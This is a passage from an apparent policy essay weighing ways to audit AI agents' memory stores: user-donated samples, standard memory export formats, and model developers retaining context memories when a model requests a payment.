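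Auditors could study a product, rather than a single payment, if users agreed to donate copies of their memory stores. If 1,000 users did so, and one store in 200 contained a dangerous standing permission, the chance of missing the problem would be below 1% (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the sample could give a wrong estimate of how common the permission is. The sample also wouldn't help a supplier whose own customer declined to take part.

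**Standard export formats** are the cheapest and least intrusive option. A useful format would include each memory's text, its dates, the sentence it came from and the method used to extract it. Mozilla's proposed card for memory systems covers whether users can export their memories; a law could also prescribe what the exported file contains. For framework makers, that requirement would resemble the car manufacturers' duty to make a reading tool available. The owner could still remove the invoice rule before exporting.

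**Records kept by the model's developer** would cover some agents that the other options miss. A law could require the developer of a hosted model to keep, for 180 days, the memories sent to the model in its context whenever the model requests a payment or another consequential action. This law would apply to a few companies that regulators already know.

A developer may not be able to tell now which lines of the context came from memory, so frameworks would need to mark them. The developer still wouldn't have the rest of the memory store, or anything from a model that runs locally. Having developers keep the context would add to the private information held by a few very large companies, and it would override the no-retention promises some of them make to business customers. But if a firm keeps its notes on its own laptop, the developer might have the only copy of the invoice rule that the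 firm couldn't edit.
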